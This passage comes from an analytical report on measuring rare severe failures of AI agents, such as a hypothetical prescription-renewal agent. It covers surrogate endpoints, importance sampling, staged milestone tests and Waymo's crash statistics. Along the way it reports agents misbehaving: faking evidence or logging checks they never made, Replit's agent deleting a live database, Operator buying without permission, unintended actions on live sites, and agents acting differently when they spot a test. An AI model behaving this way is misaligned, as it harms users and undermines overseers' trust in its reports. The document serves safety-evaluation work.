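| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
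|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |

The drugs killed about one patient in 21 over those 10 months. The investigators stopped the moricizine part of the trial in August 1991, also because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry.

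Less serious harms would not have given a warning either, because fainting, heart failure and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups. The investigators could not explain why the drugs killed people.

CAST shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate that predicts harm and still increase the harm. The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, or the drugs may have done separate damage that the beat count did not reflect. Either could happen with an AI agent. Rule-breaking may be a sign of a careless clinician, but an agent that has learned to follow every rule may be no better at noticing that a patient is ill.

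### Takeovers by human drivers

For years, companies testing driverless cars in California had to report how often the car or its safety driver switched off the automated system. People often compared companies by their number of these takeovers per mile. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat this rate as a measure of safety. Doing so misleads people and gives companies a reason to lower the rate rather than improve the car.

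Better software may also make drivers worse at stepping in, because they come to trust the car and pay less attention. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles and its driver catches 99 of them, so there are 99 takeovers and one crash. After an update, the car gets into only 20 and the less alert driver catches 18, so takeovers fall by 82% even though crashes rise from one to two.

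The software in this example has improved, and without a driver the new version would crash less often than the old one. But a company could produce the same fall in takeovers by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Zhao and colleagues argue that anyone who uses takeovers as evidence of safety must work out how the software, the drivers and any automatic safety systems affect one another.

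For the renewal agent, the surrogate endpoint is a correction by the reviewing physician. But a physician who has approved 500 sensible renewals in a row may not read the next one closely. A company that is rewarded for a low correction rate has little reason to check whether physicians are still reading carefully.

California stopped requiring takeover reports in April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the California DMV, explained that companies had been overreporting routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead:

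- stops in a traffic lane from which a person has to retrieve or drive the car
- takeovers by a test driver after a system failure
- hard braking during testing, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour
- total miles driven

These events are closer to real danger than the old ones, but they can also mislead. Federal regulators investigated the driverless-car company Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason and other vehicles ran into them. Hard braking can cause crashes like these, but it can also prevent crashes, so a company that trained its cars to brake less could make them either safer or more dangerous. The new rule also counts only braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, so the reports would leave out a car that braked slightly less sharply, whether or not it stopped in time.

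### Hard braking and near-crashes

There is good evidence that hard braking identifies dangerous roads. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with hard braking recorded by Google's Android Auto, which connects phones to cars. Hard braking was recorded on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes were. On California's local roads, drivers averaged about 30,000 hard-braking events and 7.5 crashes per million miles, so hard braking was roughly 4,000 times as common.

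Roads with more hard braking also had more crashes in both states, after the researchers controlled for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps. One short stretch where two busy Californian freeways meet had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for the state's freeways.

However, the strength of the link varied widely between the two states. The coefficient relating crashes to the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model used natural logarithms, a road with ten times as much hard braking would have about 70% more crashes in Virginia but only 5% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but a tester who applied Virginia's figure to California would badly overestimate the difference in crashes between roads.

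The study also compared places rather than drivers. A junction where people often brake hard is probably dangerous, but that doesn't show that a driverless car that brakes hard half as often as people is half as likely to crash there. To support that claim, researchers would need the hard-braking and crash rates of many different driving systems on the same roads.

Near-crashes resemble crashes more closely, since the driver only just avoids a collision. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a study that recorded everyday driving, and compared them with real crashes. It concluded that near-crashes are useful for studying moderate and high-severity events, but that their validity for extreme crashes still needs to improve. Testers most need a surrogate for extreme crashes, because these are too rare to count.

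How researchers select near-crashes also matters. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* used extreme value statistics to check the near-crashes in an earlier study of 100 cars. With both of its methods, it found a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which a driver almost hit the vehicle ahead. Crashes with minor injuries are probably a better surrogate for deaths than near-crashes are, because the car has already hit something.

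### Reliability scores for AI agents

AI researchers have started to measure how dependably agents behave, as well as how often they succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of dependability, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety. It applies these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

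| Group | What the measures cover | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same actions in the same order and cost the same | Results still varied between runs, even for the newest models |
| Robustness (3) | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most coped with faults and formats, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded |
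| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it is right | Confidence matched success rates better in newer models, but was not reliably higher on tasks they got right |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks set constraints, and how badly | The newest models broke fewer constraints |

The agents worked on 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions five ways, and made tools fail at random in about a fifth of calls. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

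This is evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically make an agent dependable. The predictability results matter for the renewal agent, which has to decide which requests to hand to a physician. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying the tasks they got wrong.

None of this shows how often an agent fails severely, and some of the measures can worsen when an agent becomes safer. The score for consistent results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. If the renewal agent missed the same patient's kidney disease in all five runs, it would score a perfect 1 for that case. If an update let it catch the disease in one of the five runs, the score would fall to 0.36.

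The safety score is closer to what a regulator needs. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations, with low, medium and high severity weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the overall average so that good scores elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. But the score itself can hide them, because four low-severity violations in 10,000 tasks and one high-severity violation in 10,000 both give 0.9999. Finding no violations would also prove little, because with 26 tasks run five times each, the upper bound on the violation rate would still be 2.3% if all the runs are independent, and about 11% if only the tasks are independent.

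Rabanser and colleagues try to connect their measures with real harm. They discuss three incidents: an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without permission, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. For each, they name measures that could have served as a warning, such as checks for unauthorised actions in Operator's case.

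This argument relies on hindsight. With twelve measures, it is easy to find one that fits almost any failure. Rabanser and colleagues do not report scores for those three systems from before the incidents, or show that agents with lower scores cause more incidents in use. The measures may well predict severe failures, but the study doesn't test this. Rabanser and colleagues present them as an addition to human oversight and monitoring, and warn that people could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

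### Training against the surrogate

A surrogate that predicts failures well can stop doing so once developers try to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults could create a false sense of security.

Suppose the renewal agent breaks a rule 100 times per 10,000 renewals. Ninety of these violations are harmless, such as failing to note that the patient confirmed the dose. The other ten are dangerous, and one of those ten puts a patient in hospital. The company then trains the agent to break fewer rules. Harmless violations are the easiest to fix, so training removes 80 of them and none of the dangerous ones, leaving 20 violations per 10,000 renewals. A tester who still assumes one severe failure per 100 violations would expect 0.2 severe failures per 10,000 renewals, but the real rate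 is still 1.

Training could also make the surrogate less reliable. If the surrogate counts missing kidney checks in the agent's own notes, the agent can lower the count by recording checks it didn't make. This is a realistic concern because some of the agents in *Humans vs. Machines* handed in whole reports of findings they had no evidence for.

Choosing between versions has a milder form of the same effect. If a company tests 20 equally good versions on 1,000 renewals each, and each breaks 10 rules on average, the best will typically break only about five. If the company releases that version and quotes its score, it will appear to have halved the rate of rule-breaking, when the difference is only luck. Testing the chosen version again on fresh cases removes this error. It does not help when training has broken the link between the surrogate and the harm, because the new cases would show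 the same misleading improvement.

Outside testers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one surrogate secret from the developers. They can also prefer events that are hard to fake, such as a dangerous drug combination recorded by a pharmacist, over the agent's reports about itself.

### Validating a surrogate for agents

To meet the trial-level standard, researchers would need several versions of the agent whose severe failure rates they already know. For each version, they would divide the surrogate rate and the severe failure rate by the clinicians' corresponding rates, then see how well the first ratio predicts the second. Manyara and colleagues recommend checking such predictions on trials left out when fitting the model. For agents, this means predicting a version's failure rate before anyone has measured it.

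The accuracy of the prediction determines how good the surrogate result has to be. In drug research, the surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that reliably predicts a real benefit. The next table applies this idea to a ratio margin of 1.5. It assumes that the two ratios are equal on average and that testers have measured the new agent's surrogate ratio accurately.

| Typical error when predicting the severe-failure ratio | Highest surrogate ratio at which the agent passes |
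|---|---|
| A factor of 1.2 | 1.01 |
| A factor of 1.5 | 0.68 |
| A factor of 2.2 | 0.31 |

An agent that breaks rules as often as clinicians do could pass if the surrogate is excellent, but it would have to break them less than a third as often if the surrogate is mediocre. The thresholds would be even stricter if the researchers had only ten versions to learn from.

Measuring the severe failure rates takes the most data. Estimating a version's rate to within about 22% requires around 20 severe failures, or 200,000 renewals at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Ten such versions would take 2 million renewals, compared with 2.56 million for a single comparison with clinicians at a margin of 1.5, and the result could help judge many later versions. The study would be worthwhile for a company that updates its agent every few months, but the company could not run it before its first release.

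The study would need fewer renewals if it included deliberately weakened versions of the agent, run with the same safeguards as the degraded agent in a noninferiority trial. An agent that fails 50 times per 10,000 renewals would produce about 20 failures in 4,000. But a surrogate that distinguishes terrible agents from mediocre ones may not distinguish mediocre agents from good ones, so some versions would have to be about as safe as clinicians.

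The agent versions used to validate a surrogate need to differ from each other in the ways that future versions will. Testing ten minor updates of one model would provide little evidence about whether the surrogate works for a different model. At least a few versions should come from developers who trained their agents to do well on the surrogate, since later developers will probably do so too. A surrogate's validity can also depend on the setting. Manyara and colleagues report that delayed tumour growth predicts survival better for some treatments, cancer types and stages than for others. Similarly, a surrogate that works for blood-pressure tablets may fail for blood thinners.

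Researchers should choose the surrogate before they see the severe failures. If they tested twelve independent measures, none of which predicted failure, there would be a 46% chance that at least one appeared to predict it at the 5% level. The people who judge severe failures should not know the surrogate results.

No single company will probably have enough versions for this, but a state that supervises several prescription pilots could require them all to record the same surrogate events, and could collect the patients' hospital records itself. In the meantime, surrogates can give regulators a reason to stop a test. If the renewal agent skipped kidney checks ten times as often as clinicians, a monitoring committee should not wait for a patient to be hospitalized before acting.

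## Estimating rare failures by simulation, staged tests and extrapolation

Testers can keep the severe failure as the outcome, rather than use a surrogate endpoint, and learn about it sooner by choosing dangerous cases, testing a task one stage at a time, or extrapolating from the worst cases they have seen. These methods take far fewer tests than waiting for failures to occur, and much of the work can be done in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. But the testers have to know something about where failures come from, and any mistake about that causes an error in the estimate.

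### Testing dangerous cases more often

Suppose one in 100 renewal requests comes from a patient with failing kidneys. The agent fails severely on one in 100 of these requests and never with other patients, so its overall rate is 1 per 10,000. A random sample of 4,000 requests would include about 40 from kidney patients and would probably produce no severe failure. If the company instead draws half of the 4,000 requests from kidney patients, it can expect 20 severe failures.

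The raw result, 20 failures in 4,000, is 50 times the true rate. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each case x a weight w(x), its share of real requests divided by its share of the test:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(x) F(x)

Here n is the number of tests, and F(x) is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. Kidney patients have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and everyone else has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 20 failures each have a weight of 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 4,000, or 1 per 10,000. A random sample would need 200,000 renewals to produce as many failures.

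The table shows how two mistakes would affect the estimate. Rates are per 10,000 renewals.

| Situation | True rate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The company has the right weights and tests every type of case | 1 | 1 |
| Kidney patients make up 4% of real requests, but the company assumes 1% | 4 | 1 |
| One request in 1,000 comes from a patient just out of hospital, the agent fails in a fifth of these cases, and the test leaves them out | 3 | 1 |

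The estimate is right on average only if the weights are right and every type of case that can fail has some chance of being tested. More testing would not correct for wrong weights or for types of case that the test never includes.

Even then, the estimate from a single set of tests can be badly wrong. Suppose patients just out of hospital make up one in 10,000 test cases, a tenth of their share in real use, so each has a weight of 10. In 4,000 tests, the agent has a 92% chance of failing with none of these patients, which leaves the estimate at about 1 per 10,000. A single failure with one of them adds 25 per 10,000. The company runs only one set of tests, although the average over many sets would be the correct 3 per 10,000.

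Testers often protect against this by drawing part of the test from the ordinary mix of cases. The risk-assurance company DNV recommends this in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which describes simulated tests of cruise control and a small drone. If half the test comes from the ordinary mix, no case can have a weight above 2, which limits how much a single unexpected failure can distort the estimate.

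The ordinary cases also make it hard to certify an agent this way. In the renewal test, the agent had no severe failures on 2,000 patients without kidney disease. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such patients could still be as high as 15 per 10,000. The company would need 60,000 clean renewals to lower that bound to 0.5 per 10,000. Importance sampling therefore shortens a certification test only if the company has some other reason to believe that ordinary cases are safe.

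### Accelerated driving tests

For cars, that reason sometimes comes from physics. A car with no other vehicle or obstacle within reach will not hit one in the next second. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used this to speed up crash testing. The researchers built simulated traffic from records of real driving and trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, the surrounding cars drove as people do. In one training experiment, the researchers could discard 99.3% of the time steps because no crash was close.

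The tested driving system crashed about once in 6.3 million runs of 400 metres in ordinary simulated traffic, and about once in 310 in the adversarial traffic. After reweighting, the crash rate from adversarial traffic agreed with the ordinary rate within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs in adversarial traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. For trips of 25 kilometres, the reduction was smaller, but more than 900-fold.

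The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and fed its software simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each without the method.

They also found that the reweighted crash rate came out too low when the network learned only from traffic it was generating itself. Crashes still became more frequent during training, so the method appeared to be working. The researchers fixed the error by collecting the training data with a separate policy that didn't change. A company without 190 million ordinary runs for comparison might not have noticed it.

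The two crash rates agree, which shows that the reweighting worked, but both came from the same simulator, so their agreement doesn't show that the simulated traffic matched real roads. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, two of the six layers in a standard description of driving conditions. They left out layers such as the weather, so a car that can't see in heavy rain could still do well in their simulations.

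Some of the same researchers have since proposed an independent test that any company's car could take without giving the testers access to its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines accelerated traffic with something like a human driving test, in which the car has to handle a fixed list of situations. The paper includes the driving test partly because, in a study it cites, over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, a test made up only of dramatic situations would leave out the conditions in which most crashes happen.

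### Rare outputs of language models

Rare failures in language models can come from unusual requests or from unlucky random sampling of words in reply to ordinary requests. Researchers have used importance sampling for both.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random input would make each of three very small models produce a particular word or part of a word. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They measured these probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each method about 65,000 runs to estimate them. Searching for inputs that triggered the output and reweighting them generally worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than random sampling.

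Parulekar and Liu (2026) later tested these methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, with less encouraging results. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs because it never found an input that triggered them. One of the extrapolation methods gave estimates that were too high. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another. The best method depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates, and the penalty should be heavy when the estimates are used to decide whether to release an agent.

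A test that asks each question once can easily miss the second source of failures, unlucky replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always produced the most likely next word. When the researchers instead picked its words at random in the usual way and sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

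To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues adjusted each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Llama's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning. A company that tests its renewal agent on only one phrasing of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

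Much rarer events can be estimated, though not very precisely. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a copy of the model to produce the event and then reweighted its output. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two fairly small models. For the rarest group in their most easily checked experiments, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the retraining. But with 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. With that much error, an estimate of 1 per 10,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.06 to 16 per 10,000.

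According to Yang and colleagues, such errors can stay hidden because training tends to favour the ways of failing that it finds first, which makes the others rarer in the sample. The missing failures would have had the largest weights, so the weights that testers see can look reassuringly similar. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different approach, which looks for rare outputs by repeatedly altering text that the model has already written. Yang and colleagues tried this method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 and found none.

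Long tasks make the weights harder to control because the weight of a whole answer is the product of the ratios for each word. If the original model and the altered copy differ by 1% on each of 1,000 words, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. An agent can write many thousands of words while completing a task. These experiments measured properties of text, not what agents did with tools, so the methods have not yet been shown to work on the failures that matter most for release. Methods that alter the model also require access to its internal workings, which an outside tester may not have.

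### Splitting a task into stages

Many severe failures require several things to go wrong in turn. Splitting estimates the chance of each step separately and multiplies the results:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2)

Suppose the renewal agent overlooks a warning in the patient's record in 1 of 20 cases. In 1 of 20 of those, it renews the drug without asking a physician, and in 1 of 25 of those, the pharmacy's software fails to block the renewal. If every such renewal puts a patient in hospital, the failure rate is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/25, or 1 in 10,000.

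The company could run 400 simulations of each stage and expect 16 to 20 mistakes at each. Those 1,200 runs would estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 65,000 complete renewals.

The second and third stages have to start from situations the agent actually gets into. A company that writes its own examples of overlooked warnings may make them too simple. If the agent overlooks warnings mainly in confusing records, those records may also make it overconfident. If it then fails to ask a physician half the time instead of 1 time in 20, the true failure rate would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the estimate.

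Testers can let the agent reach these situations itself, rather than inventing them, and copy the ones that look dangerous. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this with partly written answers. Suppose a model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and one begins badly. The tester replaces it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0002, and lets the model finish them all. If five copies end in a harmful answer, they add 5 × 0.0002, or 1 in 1,000, to the estimate. To save computing time, the tester also drops some of the harmless answers and gives the rest more weight.

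The researchers proved that this estimate is right on average no matter how the tester decides which answers look dangerous. A poor choice only makes it less precise. The method also doesn't need an altered copy of the model. For an agent, though, the tester would have to copy the whole situation, including files, messages and the state of every tool. The tester can do this in a simulated pharmacy but not with a real patient.

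### Ten clean runs at each of four milestones

Developers also use stages to test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. They divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared situation before each one, and see whether it passes that milestone. The severe failure here is completing the whole task, so a clean record means the agent never passed a milestone.

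In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a record shows about an agent that keeps trying. They used a published test of two early Gemini models from 2024. The task had four milestones, and each model failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. They asked how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

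The answer was 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and only 10 if it keeps its progress. (A more exact computer-assisted calculation raised the 169 to 185.)

To see why, take an agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone. It would have a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 runs, so the test only just rules it out. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs to pass four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Such a streak could begin at 166 places in a series of 169 attempts, so the agent's chance of achieving one in the series is about 1%.

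If the agent keeps its progress, it completes the task once it has succeeded four times, even if it fails in between. There are 210 ways to choose which four of ten attempts succeed. The next table gives this agent's chance of completing the task.

| Attempts | Every failure sends the agent back to the start | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 11 | 0.04% | 1.2% |
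| 50 | 0.3% | 65% |
| 169 | 0.9% | Over 99.9% |

The same 40 failed runs can therefore be mildly reassuring or almost worthless. An agent that saves files and notes as it works probably keeps much of its progress, so testers should use the smaller number unless they can show that failures erase that progress.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that the chance of completing a four-milestone task is at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a developer would need about 1,200 failed runs if the agent loses its progress after every failure, and about 16 million if it keeps it. Many tasks fall between these extremes because the agent can save its work at only some milestones. The long stretches between saves are then the main obstacle, so the developer should concentrate its runs there.

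These figures depend on a transport assumption that the test doesn't check. Whatever has happened earlier, the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use must be no higher than in the prepared runs. The agent must also be unable to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route.

The words "whatever has happened before" matter a great deal. Suppose that on 8.8% of occasions the agent finds an approach that gets it through every milestone, and otherwise it gets through none. It would do no better in the 40 separate runs than the agent in the table, but its chance of completing the task in its first four attempts would be 8.8% instead of 1 in 16,600.

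The prepared situations may also be harder than the real ones. An agent that reached the third milestone by itself may understand its files better than one that starts there with somebody else's. Højmark and colleagues (2024), cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, found that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete a whole task. Developers could check part of the assumption by letting agents reach the early milestones themselves and comparing their success rate from there with the rate in the prepared runs.

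### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test of 1,000 requests will probably not include the most dangerous request in a million. But if the worst requests in larger and larger samples become more dangerous in a regular way, testers can extend the pattern. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this:

1. For each test request, estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. It can be tiny even if the model has never responded that way.
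2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous requests.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one request in n would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in big samples behave. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose the renewal company finds that one request in 100 has at least a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of a severe failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast multiplies the exponent by two-thirds again for each further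 tenfold increase.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Forecast chance of a severe failure on the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Extrapolation magnifies measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 1 in 30,000, the last forecast would have been 1 in 310, so a threefold difference in that measurement changes the forecast fivefold.

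Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among as many as 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the worst.

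They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole period of use, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. With 1,000 test requests and up to 500,000 in use, the average error was a factor of about 20. Even a factor of ten either way is too much for certification, because if the limit is 1 severe failure per 10,000 renewals and the forecast is 0.5 per 10,000, the true rate could be 5. The method is better suited to warnings. If it forecasts a dangerous answer within the first 100,000 requests, the company has a reason to look for that answer before release.

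Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. Measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples, so Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling, which needs fewer. Angell and colleagues have since combined importance sampling with extrapolation. They took 7,725 reworded harmful requests and used 30% of them to forecast how dangerous the worst of the rest would be. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would usually have put different wordings of the same request in both.

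Jones and colleagues assumed that the requests in the test and in use come from the same source, and did not study what happens if they don't. People who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail. Requests to the renewal agent can also change without any misuse, for example when a new drug comes on the market after the test. The line that the company fitted doesn't account for that drug's interactions.

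### Realistic tests and contained tests

All of these methods depend on the test resembling real use. Simulated patients, like the actors in the AMIE study, may know and mention more than real ones do. For machines, DNV says that a statistical bound from a simulator holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the testers use the right mix of operating conditions.

Testers can check a simulator against common events. If the renewal agent, working under supervision, hands 28% of real requests to a physician but only 10% of simulated ones, the simulated requests are probably too easy. Similar handover rates would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the simulator gets the rare cases right, for the same reason that a surrogate needs validation.

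Testing the agent in the real world would address this problem, but its mistakes would then have real consequences. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Keeping test agents off live websites is sensible, but it makes some tests less informative. A developer can replace a live site with a recorded copy, which works as long as the agent does what the developer expected. If the agent submits a form that nobody thought to record, the copy has no realistic response, so the test can't show what would have happened next. A working imitation of the site can respond to unexpected actions, but someone has to build it and guess how the real site would react. An agent that recognises the imitation may also behave differently there.

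The driving researchers compromised by testing a real car in simulated traffic. The renewal company could do the reverse, giving the agent real requests as they arrive while a clinician makes the actual decisions. The agent would see the true mix of patients, including those who leave out information, and its orders would go to a copy of the pharmacy system that can't send anything. Outside physicians could then judge its decisions using the patients' full records.

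This arrangement would supply the right weights for importance sampling and realistic starting points for staged tests. Its main gap is in conversation, because if the agent tries to ask a patient something the clinician didn't, the testers have to let it contact the patient or make up the answer. A reasonable next step would be to let the agent ask questions but not issue prescriptions, provided someone reads each message before it goes out.

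## What the driverless-car record shows

Among autonomous systems, driverless taxis have the largest safety record that has been compared with human performance. Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, using many releases of Waymo's software. Waymo publishes how its crashes compare with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it reports, and they include crashes that other drivers caused.

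| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or had a serious injury | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone had an injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's fleet had only three serious crashes, so luck could explain part of the first difference. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and a fleet that averaged 0.6 would have a 2.5% chance of three or more. If the human figure is exact, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate therefore runs from 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of at least about 85%. The margin of 1.3 that the FDA once used for diabetes drugs would allow a rate up to 1.3 times the human rate, which is more than eight times the top of this interval.

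Waymo could show this so soon only because the difference is so large. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result on serious crashes. A fleet with a tenth of the human crash rate would need 56 million miles. At half the human rate it would need 240 million, and at three-quarters, more than a billion. Human drivers have a serious crash about every 4.7 million miles, so Waymo's record is equivalent to about 580,000 renewals by the prescription agent.

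### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

The interval allows for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive, and several choices they made in doing so could bias the result.

Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the right human benchmark is the rate of crashed vehicles rather than the rate of crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out at 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 as the benchmark would make a car that is exactly as safe as human drivers look 78% more dangerous.

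The benchmark covers human driving in the same cities and on the same kinds of road as Waymo's taxis. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be badly wrong for both. The benchmark excludes freeways, as do Waymo's figures for its taxis. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the national death rate per mile is 2.7 times as high on other roads as on freeways. Including freeways would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where the taxis drive.

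Within each city, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, using a method from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues). This can raise or lower the benchmark. Waymo's early test areas in San Francisco were safer than the county average. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) explains that after Waymo began commercial service across the county, the method put the human crash rate more than 30% above that average. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected serious crashes, so removing a 30% increase there would lower the total to about 50 and the smallest plausible reduction from 85% to 83%.

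Unreported crashes are a bigger problem for ordinary injuries. Driverless-car companies must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not hold in Waymo's cities.

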